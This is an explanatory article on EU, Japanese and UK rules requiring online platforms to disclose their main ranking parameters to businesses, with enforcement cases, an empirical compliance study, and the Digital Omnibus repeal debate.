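The rules have large gaps. They apply only if the technology replaces human judgement entirely or almost entirely. A company falls outside them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test requires more than an employee's signature, and Uber's reviewers might well have failed it, but an employer can meet it without telling applicants anything. Companies may leave trade secrets out of their answers,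 and the regulations give courts and regulators no routine way to examine what was left out. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial and credit reporting laws cover, so many borrowers will still have to rely on the federal notice with its four short reasons.

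## What must platforms tell the businesses they rank?

The EU's data protection rights belong to individuals, so a company that runs a hotel or an online shop generally can't use them to ask why a platform ranks it low. Since July 2020, businesses have had a separate law, usually called the Platform-to-Business Regulation (Regulation 2019/1150). It covers search engines and *online intermediation services*, through which businesses reach consumers, such as marketplaces, app stores and booking sites.

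Article 5 requires a marketplace to state in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine its ranking, and why these matter more than other parameters. A search engine must publish its main parameters and their relative importance. If payment for a better position is a main parameter, both must explain how businesses can pay and how payment affects their ranking.

Under Article 5(6), providers need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. But under the Regulation's preamble, a provider's commercial interests never justify hiding the main parameters. A provider can therefore keep its weights secret but must disclose its most important factors, which is close to the arrangement that Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model supports.

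### How a platform should choose its main parameters

A large marketplace may use hundreds of signals, and the Regulation does not say which of them are "main". The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) suggest a way to choose. The provider starts with the ranking's purpose, such as showing people cheap or local offers. It sorts its signals into broad categories, removes the peripheral ones, and divides the rest into subcategories. It should then look for factors that would surprise a seller because they are unrelated to product quality.

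Suppose a marketplace ranks sellers using 200 signals, of which 60 concern delivery, 50 price, 40 reviews and 50 other matters. If the last group hardly ever changes the order, the provider can leave most of it out of its explanation. But if one signal in that group greatly raises the ranking of sellers who use the marketplace's own warehouses, the provider has to disclose it, because sellers would not expect it and could act on it.

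The description must be "a true reflection of what determines ranking", whether or not sellers can change the factors. According to the preamble, it should also be based on actual data about how relevant the parameters are. Relevance here is closer to a parameter's influence than to its weight. A provider could check it with a measure like the one Paruolo and colleagues proposed, but the provider is not required to publish the result.

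The European Commission expects providers to add a "second layer" of explanation to their list of parameters. If a provider names "quality", it should say what quality consists of, and if it uses a review score, it should say whether recent reviews count for more. It cannot simply attribute its ranking to an algorithm that uses artificial intelligence. If machine learning, personalisation or random reshuffling is a main parameter, the provider should describe how strongly it can affect positions. For measures against fraud, the provider need only disclose that they exist and, in general terms, how they can affect the ranking.

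A marketplace must also tell sellers, normally at least 15 days in advance, when it changes its description of the main ranking parameters. Because the duty depends on those parameters, a marketplace that slightly adjusts its weights may not have to announce anything, even though sellers with nearly equal scores could move many places.

### What a hotel learns from Booking.com

Such a description can show a business what affects its position. In versions of its public ranking explanation from before 2026, Booking.com said that a property's position depended on how many people clicked on it, how many booked it, and how many bookings remained after cancellations. It added that reviews, prices, availability and photos affected these figures. The commission a property paid and its record of paying on time could also affect its position, as could the traveller's search and past behaviour.

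A hotel owner can learn a good deal from Booking.com's explanation. Cancellations count against the hotel, which is not obvious, and late payment can too, although it has nothing to do with the quality of the rooms. The explanation also connects things the owner can change, such as photos, with the figures that Booking.com measures.

The owner still cannot tell why a neighbour ranks higher, because different formulas can fit the same description. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two hotels in the results. The first gets 50 clicks and 3 bookings that guests keep, and the second gets 40 clicks and 7 kept bookings. If a click were worth 1 point and a kept booking 2, the first hotel would lead by 56 points to 54. Raising the value of a kept booking to 5 points would put the second ahead by 75 to 65.

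The missing amounts matter most when a business can pay to improve its ranking. If a hotel earns €40 from each €100 booking after costs and a 15 percent commission, raising the commission to 18 percent reduces this to €37. A hotel with 1,000 bookings a year would need about 81 more to earn the same total. Knowing only that commission "may" affect the hotel's position doesn't help the owner judge whether the higher rate is likely to bring in those bookings. Article 5(3) requires platforms to explain the relative effects of payment, and the European Commission suggests a simulator that shows them. The owner could also use a simulator to test when a higher commission stops being worthwhile.

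### Six platforms compared

Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation*, examined how well six platforms explained their rankings. They collected each platform's main page on ranking and everything one click away, excluding videos. A legal researcher on the team turned the Regulation and the guidelines into a checklist of 17 questions for intermediation services and 19 for search engines. One question is whether the documentation explains how a business can improve its position.

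Three Belgian legal experts, including the researcher who wrote the checklist, then scored each answer from 1 (not answered at all) to 5 (satisfactory). The table gives the average scores. The last column counts the questions whose answers most of the experts scored 3 (partial) or higher.

| Platform | Approximate length in words | Average score | Questions at least partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
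| **Intermediation services** | | | |
| Tripadvisor | 16,500 | 2.63 | 10 of 17 |
| Amazon | 2,200 | 2.57 | 11 of 17 |
| Booking.com | 4,100 | 1.75 | 1 of 17 |
| **Search engines** | | | |
| Bing | 15,400 | 3.54 | 14 of 19 |
| Google | 87,300 | 2.09 | 6 of 19 |
| Yahoo | 500 | 1.23 | 1 of 19 |

Google published about 40 times as many words as Amazon but got a lower score. The experts disagreed most about Google and Bing, which had the most pages, so some experts may have missed answers that were there, and a small website owner would be unlikely to do better. Yahoo scored low partly because it relies on Bing's documentation, which the experts did not count.

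A low score does not prove that a platform broke the law, because some of the questions come from the Commission's non-binding advice. One of these asks whether the platform describes its internal process for choosing its main parameters. But the average for five of the six platforms was below 3, and the Commission's 2023 review found that basic information on ranking was "potentially insufficient" in many cases. In an earlier study for the Commission, more than half of the business users saw no improvement in the transparency of terms and rankings.

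Sovrano and colleagues also asked 134 people in the UK and Ireland to imagine they were business users and rate the documentation of Booking.com or Tripadvisor on four statements from the checklist, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| The documentation explains | Booking.com, public | Booking.com, experts | Tripadvisor, public | Tripadvisor, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the ranking works | 3.56 | 2.33 | 3.81 | 4.66 |
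| Why the main parameters matter | 3.43 | 1.66 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| How to improve a position | 3.79 | 4 | 3.44 | 3.33 |
| How payment affects a position | 2.87 | 1 | 2.91 | 2.66 |

Both groups thought Tripadvisor was better at explaining its ranking and Booking.com was better at explaining how to improve. A platform can therefore give useful advice without explaining much about its calculation, as lenders do with reason codes. Both groups gave both platforms their lowest marks on payment.

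The public's preferences were weaker than the paper suggests. It describes the effects as medium to large, but average ratings on the first three statements differ by only 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. The public also rated Booking.com's explanation of why its parameters matter much higher than the experts did. People may be satisfied with an explanation because they do not know what is missing. Only 55 of the 134 people spent more than five minutes reading.

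### Can a program check the explanations?

Regulators can't pay three lawyers to read every platform's pages, so Sovrano and colleagues tested whether programs could assess them instead. The simplest method gave ChatGPT the documentation in pieces, asked it to score each piece on each question, and kept the highest score. The more elaborate method searched the documentation for the 20 passages most relevant to a question. GPT-4 then discarded any irrelevant passages and wrote an answer that cited the rest. A separate measure rated how much the answer explained.

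GPT-3.5 and the search method each agreed with most of the experts on 64 percent of the 108 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 without the search agreed on 54 percent, about the same as random answers. The experts had answered no to 65 of the questions, so a program that always answered no would have matched them 60 percent of the time. The best methods matched them on only four more questions than that, though Sovrano and colleagues call the results promising.

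The rating of explanations was more useful, because answers that satisfied the experts tended to get higher ratings. A regulator could use it to decide which pages a lawyer should read first. The models date from June 2023, and current ones can read far longer documents at once, so a new test might give much better results. But even a model that read documentation perfectly could not tell whether a platform had described its ranking truthfully. A regulator would need data from the ranking system to check that.

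### Booking.com and Refurbed

National authorities rarely used the Regulation in its first five years. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes two cases that changed this, and ranking was at issue in both.

French hoteliers complained that they depended on booking sites whose terms they considered unfair. The consumer and competition authority, the DGCCRF, investigated four sites and on 3 July 2025 ordered Booking.com to bring its terms into line with the Regulation by 31 January 2026. Daily penalties for non-compliance could have totalled €69.35 million. Booking.com made 44 changes, which took effect two days before the deadline.

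The authority found that Booking.com's terms fell short in six areas, including the description of the ranking parameters and their importance, notice of changes, and reasons for suspending accounts. Hoteliers' best-known complaints concerned Booking.com's power over their prices, so the order was not mainly about ranking. It came two years after the three Belgian experts had searched Booking.com's documentation for answers to 17 questions and found even a partial answer to only one.

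The Italian case concerned a much smaller company, the Austrian marketplace Refurbed, which sells refurbished electronics. On 6 November 2025, AGCOM, the Italian communications authority, decided that Refurbed had broken Article 5 because it described its main ranking parameters only after the ranking was in use, so sellers could not consider them before signing up. Refurbed had since corrected this, so AGCOM only issued a warning for this breach. AGCOM ordered Refurbed to change its terms because of a separate breach, the lack of clear instructions and annual reports on how it handled complaints.

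AGCOM's finding on ranking depended on when Refurbed published its description. Sellers in other countries can cite the finding against a platform that publishes nothing, but it is less useful against one that publishes a vague description.

### The proposal to repeal the Regulation

On 19 November 2025, less than two weeks after the Refurbed decision, the European Commission proposed to repeal the Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argues that two newer laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, contain more effective and far-reaching rules. Repeal would spare platforms from following several sets of rules on the same subject. According to BDK Advokati, the Commission also considered the Regulation under-enforced and pointed to a surprising lack of formal complaints.

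The proposal would keep a few articles until the end of 2032, including those on suspended accounts and complaints, partly because other laws, such as the directive on platform workers, refer to them. It would not keep Article 5. The Commission would keep its ranking guidelines in use because they also help to interpret the Digital Markets Act, but most platforms would no longer have the duty that the guidelines explain.

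In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands accept that some of the Regulation overlaps with newer laws but want to keep Article 5 permanently. Some of their authorities have received "a notable number" of complaints about ranking. This seems to contradict the Commission, but neither side gives figures, and businesses may have complained to national authorities without bringing formal cases.

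Their other objection concerns who enforces the rules. Under the Regulation, a hotel or seller can turn to an authority in its own country. The Digital Services Act relies mainly on the country where the platform is established, and the Digital Markets Act on the Commission. Booking.com is based in the Netherlands and Refurbed in Austria, so under those laws the French and Italian authorities would probably have had to ask another authority to act. The Dutch and Austrian governments signed the objection even though they would gain influence over these two companies if the Regulation disappeared.

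### What the newer laws would replace

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters, and any options people have to change them. BDK Advokati calls this disclosure duty "nearly identical" to the one in Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, but the two laws have different purposes and cover different companies.

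| | Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Intermediation services and search engines of any size | Online platforms, except small firms | Designated "gatekeepers" only |
| What they must do | Explain the ranking to businesses, including the effect of payment | Explain why people see what they see | Rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions |
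| Main enforcer | National authorities and courts | The platform's home country, or the Commission for the largest | The Commission |

Article 27 requires a platform to explain why it suggests certain information to its users. A traveller may be satisfied to read that a site recommends hotels based on past searches and popularity. A hotel owner also needs to know how the platform measures popularity and whether a higher commission would improve the hotel's ranking. A platform can include these details in the same text, which businesses can also read, but a regulator would have a weaker basis for demanding them.

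Article 27 also applies to online platforms, and it is unclear whether every search engine counts as one. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from Article 27, but Article 5 has no such exception. The exemption may spare a small marketplace some work, but its sellers can depend on it as heavily as other sellers depend on a large one.

Unlike Article 5, the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a seller specific reasons when it demotes an offer that it considers illegal or contrary to its terms. A seller whose offer falls because competitors have better reviews gets no such explanation, because the platform has not imposed a sanction.

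The Digital Markets Act goes further than requiring platforms to disclose that they favour their own products. It forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products above similar ones from others. But it binds only the few companies the Commission has designated, and only for particular services. Hotels could rely on it against Booking.com and websites against Google Search, but sellers on Refurbed could not. Nor could websites rely on it against Bing, which the Commission decided in 2024 not to designate.

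Repeal would also leave gaps in the Digital Markets Act. Göhsl points out in the online publication ProMarket that the Act takes its definitions of "online intermediation services" and "online search engines" from the Regulation, so lawmakers would have to write new ones.

### Where the negotiations stand

The objections have had some success. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the member states were moving towards agreement on this part of the package. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from later that month, would amend the Regulation instead of repealing it. Article 5 would stay without an end date, along with the rules on terms and conditions, suspensions, complaints and enforcement, and on platforms that favour their own products. The draft would delete the articles on data access and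 mediation, among others.

The member states settled their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the next step was negotiation with the Parliament. The European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, describes the Regulation as only partially redundant, which leaves room for a compromise that keeps Article 5. National leaders wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but lawmakers were still considering the package in early December, and the EPC urged them in *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026) to reconsider a different part. Article 5 remains in force until lawmakers change it.

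### A rating that fell overnight in Japan

Tabelog, Japan's best-known restaurant review site, rates restaurants out of 5 and gives some reviewers more weight than others. In May 2019 it changed its algorithm without announcing the change, and the ratings of 21 restaurants in a Korean barbecue chain called KollaBo fell by about 0.2 points on average. Many diners search by rating, and the chain said it lost customers and sales.

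The chain's owner sued Tabelog's operator, Kakaku.com, for about 640 million yen. It argued that the change had marked down restaurants for belonging to a chain, and that this was an abuse of a superior bargaining position under Japan's competition law. Kakaku.com replied that it had to keep its algorithm secret to stop people from manipulating the ratings. During the case it disclosed part of the algorithm to the court and the chain, which had to keep the details confidential.

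In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled for the chain and awarded it 38.4 million yen, but did not order Tabelog to stop using the new algorithm. The Tokyo High Court overturned the decision in January 2024. It accepted that the change had disadvantaged chain restaurants, but found that Tabelog had a reasonable purpose, which was to bring the ratings closer to what consumers thought of them.

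The High Court considered whether the change was fair. A restaurant could lose on that question and still have a good claim to know about the change. Under the EU's approach, a site like Tabelog would have to disclose chain membership if it was a main parameter. The Commission's advice to look for unexpected factors fits this case well, since diners and restaurants would both assume that a rating reflects the food and service. With that disclosure, the chain could have objected to the rule without first suing to discover it, though it could not have raised its restaurants' ratings by making them independent.

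Japan also has a transparency law for digital platforms, in force since February 2021. Platforms that the government designates must disclose the main factors that determine their search rankings, including whether advertising payments affect them. They must also report to the economy ministry every year, and the ministry publishes an assessment. The assessment could reveal that a platform's description is vague even if no seller dares to complain about a platform it depends on. But the law covers only very large businesses in certain sectors, such as online shopping malls with annual sales of at least 300 billion yen, and it does not cover restaurant review sites.

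### Google Search in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of Article 5 when it left the EU, so search engines there still have to publish their main parameters. It has since passed a law that lets its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, write rules for individual companies. In October 2025 the authority designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, where Google handles more than 90 percent of UK searches.

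The designation did not itself impose ranking rules. In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to rank search results fairly, explain its ranking to businesses and be able to show the authority that it treats them fairly. The proposal also covers Google's AI-generated answers, which may reduce a website's visitors even if its place in the list of links stays the same.

Google would also need an effective process for businesses to challenge how it has treated them. The EU's Regulation requires complaint systems only from intermediation services, so a shop that disappears from Google's results can read the main ranking parameters but has no right under the Regulation to have Google examine its case.
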